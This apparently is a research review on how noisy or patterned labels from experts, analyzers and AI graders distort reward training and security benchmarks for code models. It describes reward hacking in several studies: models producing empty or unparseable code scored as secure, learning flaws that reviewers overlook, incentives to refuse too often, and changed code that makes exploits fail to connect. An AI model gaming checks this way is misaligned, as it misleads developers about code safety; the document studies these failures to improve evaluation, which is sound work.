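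Models can sometimes tolerate many random errors in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model trained with wrong rewards on 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed with wrong rewards on 30% of the questions, even though J was still 0.4.

The Qwen results may make noisy rewards look more effective than they are. Completely random rewards raised another Qwen model's score on the same test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

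### Errors that depend on the code

Expert errors are seldom constant. Reviewers may catch nearly every SQL injection and miss most flaws in cryptography. The false-pass rate then depends on the answer, and the model can raise its reward by changing what it writes. The following rates are invented:

| Answer | Share at the start | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 50% | 70% |
| Insecure code with a familiar flaw | 47.5% | 5% |
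| Insecure code with a flaw that reviewers overlook | 2.5% | 80% |

On average, the reviewers pass 8.75% of the insecure code and fail 30% of the secure code. J is 0.61, so the formula for constant errors predicts that the model will learn to write secure code. But code with the flaw that reviewers overlook has the highest expected reward. At first, training mostly removes the familiar flaws, and the code gets safer. Later, code with the overlooked flaw starts to replace secure code. A developer who measured security with the same reviewers would see steady improvement throughout.

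Experts' independent labeling mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but a reward model learns the mistakes they share. If the data are scarce, it may also fit some of the random mistakes, which can do lasting damage. A trained reward model normally gives the same code the same score every time, so the code model can learn to produce code that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on arithmetic problems, where they could always check the true answer. In one experiment, the grader passed any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, but it stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and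 Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% when the model was trained with a correct grader.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers with the rewarded feature were better or worse than average before training. Rewarding a feature that often accompanies good answers usually led to a plateau, while rewarding one common in bad answers led to collapse. A security reviewer who passes any code that calls an input-checking function would make the first kind of error, and one who passes any code too convoluted to follow would make the second.

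The grader's average error rate did not predict how well the model did. When the grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the correct number, the model reached a plateau. The model ended up worse when the grader accepted them on only one side, even though the grader made fewer errors at first, because those errors consistently pushed the model's answers in one direction. By analogy, a reviewer who makes few mistakes, all in favour of the same unsafe habit, could do more harm than one who makes many unrelated mistakes.

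False fails were less dangerous, even when they followed a pattern. Egashira and colleagues had the grader reject every correct answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese and still learned arithmetic, though more slowly. A reviewer who rejects every use of a risky but legitimate function would probably have a similar effect, because the model can find another way to do the job. But if the reviewer rejects every answer to a certain kind of request, the model learns nothing about how to handle those requests.

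Patterned labeling errors can harm a model, but they don't always. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong label gets reinforced only if the model can produce the answer it rewards. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that natural false passes in a deployed set of programming tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on other problems.

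Using a correct grader for some training steps can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that using one in every ten steps mostly fixed a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using one in every two. The model usually kept the rewarded quirk and combined it with correct reasoning. If the correct grader were a panel of experts or a working exploit, checking half of all training steps would be very expensive.

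### Strict and lenient raters in one dataset

The effect of differences in strictness depends on how the developer builds the dataset. These differences are neither purely random nor tied to a type of flaw. Suppose the RiskyPy annotators had differed only in how strict they were. Both would have accepted the same 17 programs and rejected the same 20, and only the more lenient annotator would have accepted the 13 borderline ones.

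Suppose two programs, X and Y, are borderline, so a lenient annotator would label either one secure and a strict annotator would label either one insecure. Both annotators consider X slightly safer. If the lenient annotator labels X and the strict one labels Y, the dataset correctly ranks X above Y. If they swap programs, the dataset ranks Y above X. If one annotator labels both, the programs get the same label and form no pair. If programs are assigned to annotators at random, half of the pairs built from two borderline programs are therefore in the wrong order. At this flip rate of 0.5, the labels contain no information about which program is safer.

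The damage is confined to pairs in which the annotators disagree about both programs. If all 50 programs were answers to one request and a developer paired every program labelled secure with every one labelled insecure, only about 3% of the pairs would be in the wrong order, because most would include a program on which the annotators agree. A test on typical pairs might miss the problem, even if the reward model learned nothing about the borderline cases for which the developer most needed an expert.

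Having one person label both programs in a pair avoids these reversals, but it doesn't help when raters disagree about which qualities matter more. Suppose program X does everything the user asked but has a minor flaw, and program Y has no flaw but lacks a feature. A strict rater prefers Y and a lenient one prefers X. If each rates half of such pairs, the learned margin is zero, which treats the programs as equally good even though neither rater thinks they are. If strict raters happen to get 70% of the pairs, the margin is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of Y, so the reward depends on the mix of raters on the project.

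Assigning raters by subject can make this worse. If the strict rater labels all the C code and the lenient one all the Python, the reward model may learn to penalize minor flaws in C but not in Python, even though the difference came from the raters. A code model could then get a higher reward by leaving such flaws in its Python, or by choosing Python when it can. Assigning raters at random within each language would at least prevent this, and recording who gave each label would let the developer check for it.

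### Security rewards without security experts

None of the studies here trained a code model or a reward model on repeated labels from security experts. The experiments with flipped preferences used general text, and those with faulty graders mostly used mathematics or programming tests. The studies of security training took their labels from existing datasets, static analyzers or language models. These studies therefore don't show directly how disagreements between real experts affect a reward, although the security studies do show how models respond to imperfect graders.

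Wu and colleagues trained the reward model for their system, SecCoderX, on vulnerability datasets. On four benchmarks, an average of 59% of the code it flagged was labelled vulnerable, and it flagged 81% of the vulnerable code. These figures don't directly give the false-fail rate, which depends on how much of the code was vulnerable. The share was probably close to half, because Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 84% to 95% of the vulnerable code on each benchmark and was right only 50% to 52% of the time, about what it would get by flagging nearly everything. If it was exactly half, the reward model's error rates were:

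| Benchmark | Vulnerable code passed (α) | Secure code failed (β) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 19% | 80% | 0.01 |
| SVEN | 16% | 61% | 0.23 |
| ProSec | 11% | 68% | 0.21 |
| R2Vul | 29% | 27% | 0.44 |

The reward model was hardly better than chance on PrimeVul. It did best on R2Vul, which supplied the labels for its final stage of training. Some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, since Risse and colleagues found that a single function seldom contains enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable.

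Even so, the reward seems to have helped. The share of secure answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 47.6% to 54.0%. When Wu and colleagues removed the vulnerability reward, the share fell to 48.1%. This is what the theory predicts for a reward with a small positive J. The reward model also had an easier task during training than an open search for flaws, because each request specified the type of weakness to look for. However, other types of flaws could go unpunished.

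Wu and colleagues also had to stop the model from exploiting the reward by writing empty code, which would always count as safe. They compared each answer's length and structure with those of the original model's answer to the same request. Under their formula, a secure answer in the right format that closely resembles the original scores up to 8. An insecure answer of normal length scores 2, and an empty one that passes as secure scores about −3. Removing the length rule lowered the share of secure answers by 5.7 percentage points, nearly as much as removing the vulnerability reward.

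In *PurpCode* (2025), models did learn to exploit this kind of reward. When it was simply 0 or 1, they learned to produce no code, which always counted as "secure". The paper's fix was to give full reward only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal, since models should refuse malicious requests. This still leaves some incentive to refuse too often. A model with a 70% chance of writing secure code would average 0.7 by trying and 0.8 by refusing, unless another part of the reward penalises needless refusals.

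A static analyzer can have the same weakness. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) bases 60% of the reward on whether the program works and 40% on whether Bandit, an analyzer for Python, finds security problems. In a pilot evaluation of four versions of a model on 20 tasks each, Bandit reported no problems, so the security reward was always 1.0 and couldn't favour one answer over another. Sijwali and Saha don't report whether the security reward varied during training.

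The clean results do not show that the programs were secure. In one version, only 15% of the outputs were valid Python, so 17 of 20 programs could not even run, and all 20 counted as clean. An earlier comparison of three models shows the same problem:

| Model | Valid Python | No security findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 83.4% | 96.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 48.9% | 99.5% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 20.2% | 99.7% |

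Models that were worse at writing valid Python got better security results, because an analyzer can't find an unsafe function call in a program it can't parse. Under this reward, a program that doesn't parse gets 0.4 out of 1 for being "secure".

Preference training has also produced broken code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduced localized preference optimization, which compares a secure and an insecure version of a program and trains only on the parts that differ, since a repair often changes just a few characters. But the researchers found that models could satisfy the training objective with incoherent or unparseable code, which analyzers may accept as secure. This is more likely to have happened because the objective didn't require the rest of the program to make sense than because of the analyzers, which helped build the pairs but didn't grade the model's output during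 training.

The solution was to also train the model to reproduce the rest of the secure program. Without that addition, the share of insecure outputs from a StarCoder2 model fell from 11.4% to 8.0%, but the model's success rate on a test of ordinary programming also fell, from 38.9% to 27.4%. A developer who looked only at the security result would therefore have chosen the worse model.

The same study contains the closest thing to a test of label error in security preference data. GPT-4o wrote the pairs, and analyzers still found problems in 37.4% of the answers that were supposed to be secure. The researchers asked GPT-4o to fix these, then compared models trained on different versions of the data:

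| Version of the data | "Secure" answers with problems | Insecure outputs after training | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One round of repairs | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One round, remaining faulty answers removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three rounds of repairs | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

Faults in one out of eight answers did no measurable harm, but faults in more than one out of three nearly tripled the share of insecure outputs. More repair was not always better, because repeated rounds produced overcomplicated code. These results suggest that a small amount of label error need not spoil the reward, but that a large amount can do harm.

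The results in the table don't establish a safe error rate for expert labels. A "secure" answer with a remaining problem may still be safer than the insecure answer it is paired with, in which case the pair is in the right order. The same two analyzers, CodeQL and Bandit, checked both the training data and the final outputs, so any flaw that both tools miss would be absent from every column. A comparable experiment on expert labels would have several experts label the same pairs independently, train a separate model on each expert's labels, and attack the resulting code to see which model's is safest.

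## What inconsistent labels do to evaluations, and what running the code can settle

Label errors also affect the benchmarks that developers use to choose between training methods and models. These errors can make a useless method look effective or rank the less safe of two models higher, even though they don't change the model under test.

### Two models and a 10% error rate

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 functions, each either secure or vulnerable, and 100 of its labels are wrong. Model A classifies 90% of the functions correctly, and model B classifies 86% correctly.

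If the wrong labels are random, a model scores a point whenever it and the label are both right or both wrong. For a model with a true accuracy of a:

Measured accuracy = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

Model A scores 82.0% and model B 78.8%. The better model still ranks first, but its lead has shrunk from 4 points to 3.2, and even a perfect model would score only 90%. Chance is also more likely to reverse a smaller lead. If the two models' mistakes are independent, B would outscore A on a 300-function benchmark about 10% of the time, compared with 6% if all the labels were right.

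Now suppose the 100 wrong labels come from one reviewer's habit, such as calling a function vulnerable whenever it copies memory without checking the length itself. Model B learned the same habit from that reviewer's labels, so the 140 functions it mislabels include all 100 of these.

| | Functions judged correctly | Score with random errors | Score if B shares the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 820 | 820 |
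| Model B | 860 | 788 | 960 |

The worse model now wins by 14 points and also beats a perfect model, which would still score 900. B overtakes A if it shares more than 30 of the 100 errors.

### Running 35,849 labelled functions

An error rate of about 10% is realistic. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the labels in three widely used datasets, BigVul, DiverseVul and the more carefully labelled PrimeVul. Of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable, 10.5% also appeared with the label "not vulnerable". One of the two labels must be wrong, unless the code around the function differs.

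Zhang and Chen then tried to settle the labels by running the code. They gave all 35,849 entries labelled vulnerable to an AI agent, Claude Opus 5 working through Claude Code. For each function, the agent went through four steps:

1. It rebuilt the software as it was just before and just after the security fix.
2. It worked out from the fix what might be wrong with the function and how to trigger it.
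3. It wrote an input, ran it and revised it until a monitoring tool reported a fault or the agent reached a stopping condition.
4. It ran the same input on the repaired version and checked whether the labelled function had caused the fault.

This took about 20 minutes per function and cost $60,000 in total, or less than $2 each. Risse and colleagues' experts spent at least half an hour on each function.

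One fix to Zstandard, a compression library, changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. The agent corrected three of the labels because those changes only added debugging messages. It confirmed the fourth by finding an input that made the function write one byte past the end of a 192-byte block of memory. The repaired version rejected the same input with an error.

To correct a label after a failed attack, the agent had to pass seven checks, including that the disputed line had run and that the monitoring tool could have detected the suspected fault. It then had to explain from the source code why the function was not to blame. If it couldn't, the function stayed undecided.

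| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Label corrected | 43.4% | 1.5% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not successfully measured | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

"Confirmed" means the agent triggered a real fault in the function. An attacker may still be unable to reach that function in a deployed program, and the fault may not be the one described in the CVE. In the Zstandard case, for instance, the public record describes a race condition, in which the outcome depends on timing, but the agent found a missing size check.

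The corrected datasets leave out the undecided functions, so they contain only flaws that an agent could trigger or rule out. These may be easier than average for a detector too. Zhang and Chen also did not audit the functions originally labeled "not vulnerable", which make up most of the data, so any vulnerabilities the original builders missed are still mislabeled.

### Whether experts agree with the results

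Risse's team and Croft's team had each earlier judged some of the same functions by reading them. Zhang and Chen compared the agent's decisions with those judgments, leaving out functions the agent could not decide.

| Dataset | Comparison | Functions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | Agent and Risse's team | 92 | 77% | 0.55 |
| BigVul | Agent and Croft's team | 63 | 68% | 0.36 |
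| BigVul | Risse's team and Croft's team | 70 | 77% | 0.55 |
| DiverseVul | Agent and Risse's team | 87 | 78% | 0.50 |

The agent agreed with Risse's team as closely as the two human teams agreed with each other. Many of the disagreements between the agent and Risse's team arose because they were answering different questions. Risse's team asked whether the function caused the flaw that the patch repaired, while the agent looked for any fault it could trigger. In 17 of the 21 BigVul cases where they differed, the agent had triggered a fault in a function that the team called secure. In seven of these cases, the team had located the CVE's flaw in another function, and in the other ten it had decided that the change was not a security fix.

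Zhang and Chen also reviewed 581 of the labels the agent had checked, without seeing its decisions. Their consensus supported 90% to 92% of the agent's confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93% to 99% of its corrections. If the rates for confirmations hold for the whole audit, about 1,900 of the 20,510 confirmed labels lack adequate support. The evidence for most of these would be incomplete, and fewer than 500 would be contradicted.

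This review was less independent than "blinded" suggests. Zhang and Chen had helped define the criteria, and they worked from the agent's own inputs and logs. A log that records a memory fault makes the agent's decision easy to guess. The review is good evidence that the agent followed its rules, but weaker evidence that someone working independently would assign the same labels.

### What corrected labels did to detectors' scores

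Zhang and Chen tested five vulnerability detectors before and after the corrections. The table gives their F1 scores on BigVul. In the middle column, the detectors are unchanged and only the test labels have been corrected.

| Detector | Original labels | Corrected test labels | Retrained on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.5% |
| LineVul | 85.5% | 59.4% | 66.5% |
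| DeepDFA | 67.8% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| ReVeal | 33.4% | 22.3% | 19.8% |
| Devign | 27.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% |

Every score fell by 4 to 27 points when the test labels changed. On DiverseVul, where scores started much lower, they fell by 5 to 9 points.

LineVul still found about 81% of the functions labelled vulnerable, but the share of its alarms that matched the labels fell from 91% to 47%. Judging by its precision with and without the corrected functions, about 38% of its alarms were on functions that the audit had relabelled as not vulnerable. The figure is 40% for CodeT5 but only 17% for DeepDFA. CodeT5 and LineVul had apparently learned to flag code that a security fix was likely to change, which counted as correct under the old labels.

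As in the example of models A and B, this changed the ranking, moving DeepDFA from third place to first. The new ranking is uncertain, though, because Zhang and Chen chose a new alarm threshold for DeepDFA with the corrected labels but kept the old thresholds for CodeT5 and LineVul. DeepDFA was also tested on a slightly different set of functions, because it can analyse only some of them. On AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, CodeT5 stayed well ahead, at 0.97 against 0.90.

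Retraining on corrected labels raised the scores of four of the five detectors on each dataset. To test whether the detectors had become better at finding real flaws, Zhang and Chen removed the relabelled functions from the test set. On DiverseVul, four retrained detectors still beat their earlier versions. On BigVul, only DeepDFA did, and LineVul's score fell from 78.5% before retraining to 71.5% after. The BigVul gains therefore came mostly from detectors no longer flagging the relabelled functions. The retrained detectors had fewer vulnerable examples to learn from, and each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

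### Fewer warnings without a confirmed security gain

A static analyzer can distort an evaluation in the same way as a reviewer with a fixed habit. In the study that produced the RiskyPy labels, Lunghi and colleagues measured the effect of giving code models an analyzer's warnings. They designed two methods in which the analyzer Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If Semgrep raises a warning, the system deletes the flagged code, shows the warning to the model and lets the model continue. They also tested two existing methods that analyse a finished program and have the model revise it.

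In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, these methods significantly increased the share of working programs that drew no warnings from the analyzer used to guide the models. The gain was significant in only two comparisons when measured with the benchmark's own security check.

An LLM judge checked the programs' security without running them, so the other ten comparisons don't prove that there was no gain. At the judge's error rates on programs where both human annotators agreed, a real improvement of 10 percentage points would show up as about 7 points, or five of RiskyPy's 73 tasks, which is usually too few for a statistically significant result. With the best of the three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, one of the new methods raised the share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%.

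SecEvalPlus, a benchmark of 140 Python tasks that runs security tests, provides firmer evidence. Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed those tests. Feedback from an analyzer can't train a model to avoid flaws the analyzer doesn't detect, and a benchmark that relied on these two analyzers would have passed nearly all the insecure programs.

### Grading by attack in BaxBench

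BaxBench, the third benchmark in the study, grades code by attacking it. A model writes a backend application, the part of a web service that runs on the server, from a specification. The benchmark starts the application, tests whether it works and then runs prepared exploits against it. A successful exploit proves that the application is vulnerable, so nobody has to judge whether the code looks dangerous.

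A failed exploit is harder to interpret. BaxBench's specifications require the application to accept connections from outside its container, since the tests couldn't reach it otherwise. One Semgrep rule warns against this setting. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the setting after the warning, despite instructions to put the task first. The exploits then failed because they couldn't connect. Counting only successful attacks would have made the models' code seem safer.

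BaxBench's functional tests expose the problem because an unreachable application fails them too. A developer should therefore count an application as secure only if it also works. The empty and unparseable programs from the previous section would fail this requirement.

### The dispute over AI patches

In August 2026, two groups began to disagree publicly about how often AI models can repair vulnerabilities. One of them, the password manager company 1Password, described its study in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The company had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 write 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed flaws, all with complicated fixes. It excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix. Of the rest, 26.0% were clean repairs.

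The security company Trail of Bits replied in September with a post titled "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* reports that Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw. Wheeler adds that Trail of Bits itself said this figure greatly overstates how many patches fixed the flaw.

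Much of the gap comes from different definitions of success:

| What counts as success | Judged by | Share of patches |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied exploit no longer works | Trail of Bits | 86% of 3,067 |
| The flaw is gone and the patch adds no new one | 1Password | 46.1% of 6,080 |
| The application's other behaviour is also unharmed | 1Password | 26.0% of 6,080 |

A flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, shows how a patch can pass the first test but not the second. The software passed user input to an evaluator that could run dangerous commands. Both models often blocked certain characters in the input, which can stop the known exploit, but an attacker might find an input that works without those characters. The right fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one. 1Password reports that more than a third of the patches it counted as complete fixes had a similar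 weakness. A stricter reviewer might have rejected them, which would have lowered both of 1Password's figures.

The test conditions also account for some of the gap. Wheeler says the review found that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work. 1Password did this deliberately, to simulate developers with bad information. It reports clean repairs in 31% of cases when the guidance was correct and 15% when it was wrong. The 26.0% depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers included, and is weak evidence of how the models would do with good information and better tools.

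The grading was also open to doubt. 1Password's figures come from Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, in which the two models graded each other's patches and their own. The researchers averaged the grades, and people reviewed cases where the models disagreed. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, cites the paper's own finding that the automated grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. With five possible grades, this is far better than chance, but it leaves plenty of room for error.

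The critique also describes a faulty reference answer. The graders treated the maintainers' official repairs as correct, but the repair for one of the six flaws, in Linux, contained a small bug that the maintainers fixed in their next change. Of 783 AI patches for this flaw, 248 reproduced the bug. The graders noticed it in 24 of those, so the patches scored better than they should have.

The misleading prompts lowered the share of clean repairs, while the graders' oversights in the Linux case raised it. Neither 26% nor 86% is a good estimate of how often current models can fix a vulnerability.

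Both sides also had interests in the outcome. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in the open-source patching programme that the 1Password paper criticised. Trail of Bits was also the previous employer of Hussain and all the paper's authors. 1Password was introducing a new research unit with the paper.

### Tests that ask for more than a blocked exploit

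A better comparison applies both a weak and a strict test to the same patches. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study that did this for 112 bugs. Patches from the newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but passed the tests that the maintainers had written for their own fix only about 61% of the time. One patch for a PHP bug raised an error whenever the input looked unusual, which prevented the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

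Another benchmark, PatchBench, had a similar result. Wheeler reports that its tests check whether a patch removes the flaw and leaves the software working, and that the best agent solved 59% of its 213 tasks.

Maintainers' tests can also be too strict. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, explain that such tests encode not only the removal of the flaw but also where its cause lies and the best way to fix it. A patch that solves the problem differently may fail. In the Northwestern study, one agent wrote a correct fix and its own test, but the test clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark scored the fix as a failure. The 61% may therefore be somewhat too low.

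Faulty tests can affect a large part of a benchmark. OpenAI audited a coding benchmark of about 730 tasks and found that some tests rejected correct programs because they required details the task didn't mention, while others passed incomplete programs. An automated check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken and human annotators flagged 34.1%, so reviewers can disagree even about whether a test is fair.

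### What running the code leaves open

An execution oracle can detect only the flaws that its inputs trigger. An application that withstands every exploit in BaxBench may still contain a flaw for which nobody wrote an exploit. VulValidate's agent could write new attacks for each function, and it had the fix to show where to look, which a tester searching for unknown flaws would not have. It still left more than a fifth of the functions undecided.

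The test may also run the wrong code. One BigVul entry contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the faulty line is in the missing part, so the shortened version runs without trouble. Conversely, in the agent's first attempt on Zstandard, the faulty memory write came from the agent's own test program, which ran none of the library's code. A careless tester could have recorded that as a confirmed vulnerability.

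Some flaws produce no visible fault. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules and rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. If the invoice application let customers open one another's invoices by changing a number in the web address, the server would return a normal page. A test could catch this only if its author knew that customers should see only their own invoices. If the specification mistakenly let everyone see all invoices, a test based on it would pass, and a person would have to notice that the design was unsafe.

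Running an attack can settle part of a disagreement about severity. If an exploit works without an account, the CVSS value for Privileges Required is None. But running the attack can't settle whether a malicious PDF sent by email counts as a network attack, because that is a scoring convention. It also can't show how many customers use a risky setting. If the security firm and the maintainers of MinIO had both run the attack on a MinIO server, they would have seen the same files leak, but the firm could still have rated the flaw high and the maintainers medium. The right rating depends on how people deploy the software and who holds the root token, and testers have to make assumptions about both.

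## Which ways of combining expert judgements help

Many disagreements between experts remain even after someone runs the code, and much labelled code is never run. A developer with several experts' labels for the same item therefore has to merge them or keep them separate. Each method removes some kinds of disagreement but not others.

### Majority vote

Suppose three raters label a function secure or insecure. Each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

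Three raters: a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

Five raters: a⁵ + 5a⁴(1 − a) + 10a³(1 − a)²

For raters who are 78% accurate, the figure implied by the RiskyPy labels if errors are symmetric and independent, this gives:

Three raters: 0.475 + 0.402 = 0.876

Five raters: 0.289 + 0.407 + 0.230 = 0.926

The gain depends on why the raters are wrong 22% of the time. In the second row below, 15% of the functions contain something that misleads every rater, and the remaining errors are independent slips. In the third row, the right label for 44% of the functions depends on a file that nobody has seen, so the raters guess at random on those and get all the others right.

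| Why raters make mistakes | One rater | Three raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 78% | 87.6% | 92.6% |
| 15% of functions fool everyone, plus slips | 78% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| 44% of functions need an unseen file | 78% | 78% | 78% |

Majority voting does not improve on the coin tosses in the last row, even though they are independent, because each toss is right only half the time. Voting would also gain nothing if the raters all guessed "insecure" whenever they lacked the file, because they would all give the same answer.

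In the severity survey by Wunder and colleagues, individual security professionals chose the reference band in 55% of ratings, but the most popular band matched the reference for seven of the eight flaws. The exception was the banking apps, where medium beat high by 44 votes to 41. The median rating also matched for seven flaws, but missed stored cross-site scripting instead of the banking apps. Much of the disagreement looked like occasion noise, which averages out over many people.

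Voting did worse on the Scope question. For the two scripting flaws, 38 of 97 raters (39%) gave the reference answer, Changed. A majority vote of three such raters would give that answer only 34% of the time. A much larger panel would almost never give it, because when most raters share a misreading, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Dawid–Skene

A majority vote counts a strict rater's "insecure" as much as a lenient rater's, although the lenient rater's is stronger evidence. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model in 1979 that takes account of this. It gives each rater a table of error rates:

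π_j(k, l) = the probability that rater j gives label l when the true label is k

Nobody knows the true labels, so the model estimates them together with the tables:

1. Start with a guess for each item, usually the share of raters who chose each label.
2. Treat these guesses as probabilities of the true label. Use them to estimate how common each label is and to fill in every rater's table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate each item's probabilities. The probability of true label k is proportional to the overall frequency of k, multiplied by π_j(k, l) for every rater j who labelled the item.
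4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In this invented example, a strict, a middling and a lenient rater label ten functions:

| Functions | Strict | Middling | Lenient | Chance of "insecure" at the start | After one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Insecure | Insecure | Secure | 67% | 87% |
| 2 | Insecure | Secure | Secure | 33% | 13% |
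| 3 | Secure | Secure | Secure | 0% | 0% |

The starting guesses add up to 3 + 1.33 + 0.67 = 5 insecure functions, or half of the ten. The middling rater flagged the first two groups, which contain 4.33 of those 5. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Rater | Share of insecure functions flagged | Share of secure functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5/5 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Middling | 4.33/5 = 87% | 0.67/5 = 13% |
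| Lenient | 3/5 = 60% | 0/5 = 0% |

For the two functions that only the lenient rater called secure, step 3 gives:

If insecure: 0.5 × 1.00 × 0.867 × 0.40 = 0.173

If secure: 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.133 × 1.00 = 0.027

Probability of "insecure" = 0.173 / (0.173 + 0.027) = 0.87

Each function gets the same winning label as in a majority vote. The tables are more useful for functions that only one person has read. By these estimates, such a function would have a 71% chance of being insecure if the strict rater labelled it "insecure", and would almost certainly be insecure if the lenient rater did.

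The example also shows how the model fails. If the steps continue, the 87% rises towards 100%, and the model's estimate of the middling rater's error rate falls to zero. Ten functions are too few to justify that, because the same labels would still be about a quarter as probable if the strict rater were the one who is always right.

The raters in the example also break the model's main assumption, that their errors are independent once the true label is known. The middling rater flagged every function the lenient one did, and the strict rater flagged every function the middling one did. Raters produce this pattern if they rank the functions identically but set different thresholds for flagging them. The model then treats the middle threshold as the truth, although it is only a compromise between the raters' standards. Raters who share a bad habit are a worse problem, because the model treats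 their agreement as a sign of accuracy and lowers its estimate of the accuracy of a colleague who sees what they miss.

Two raters are too few for the method to estimate each rater's error rates. The RiskyPy labels give three independent counts, but the model has five unknowns (the share of insecure programs and two error rates for each rater). Having only one label per item doesn't work either, because a strict rater then looks the same as one who happened to receive worse code.

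Teams that label code tend to settle disputes by discussion, as Risse and colleagues did, so there is little direct evidence of how Dawid–Skene performs with security experts. The method relies on the idea that agreement with other raters reveals who is accurate. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2013) examined this idea in four surveys on different areas of cyber security, with 271 participants in total. Participants' agreement with each other had an average correlation of 0.41 with calibration, which is how well a person's estimates matched observed results. Neither experience nor self-declared expertise had a significant correlation with calibration. So a developer without known answers would do better to weight experts by consensus than by experience or self-declared expertise, although a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about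 17% of the variation in calibration between people.

### Cooke's classical model

A more direct approach is to weight experts by their results on test questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one such method, which he calls the classical model, in the 1980s. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, call the test questions seed variables, which serve to score the experts, set their weights and check whether the combined judgement is good.

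For each quantity, such as the percentage of attacks that would succeed, experts express their uncertainty by giving a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value as their best estimate, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

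Each expert gets two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's ranges were right. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose accuracy is too low get no weight.

Take two experts with ten seed questions each:

| Expert | Below range | Lower part | Upper part | Above range | Statistical accuracy |
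|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Overconfident | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.0018 |

The gap is a factor of nearly 380, too large for the overconfident expert to make up with narrower ranges. Overconfidence is also common. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies with 516 experts, and only 133 of the experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05.

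A comparison of performance weights with equal weights used about 80% of the seed questions in each study to set the weights and the rest to score the combined judgements. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two approaches were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur less than one time in a million. The advantage came from the narrower ranges that performance weights produced, since equal weights had slightly better statistical accuracy, averaging 0.54 against 0.43.

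Cooke is assessing his own method here, and the weights it gives experts can be unstable. A study of melting ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When the weights were recalculated with three questions left out at a time, only eight experts ever received any weight, and seven of those eight had none of it in some rounds and all of it in others.

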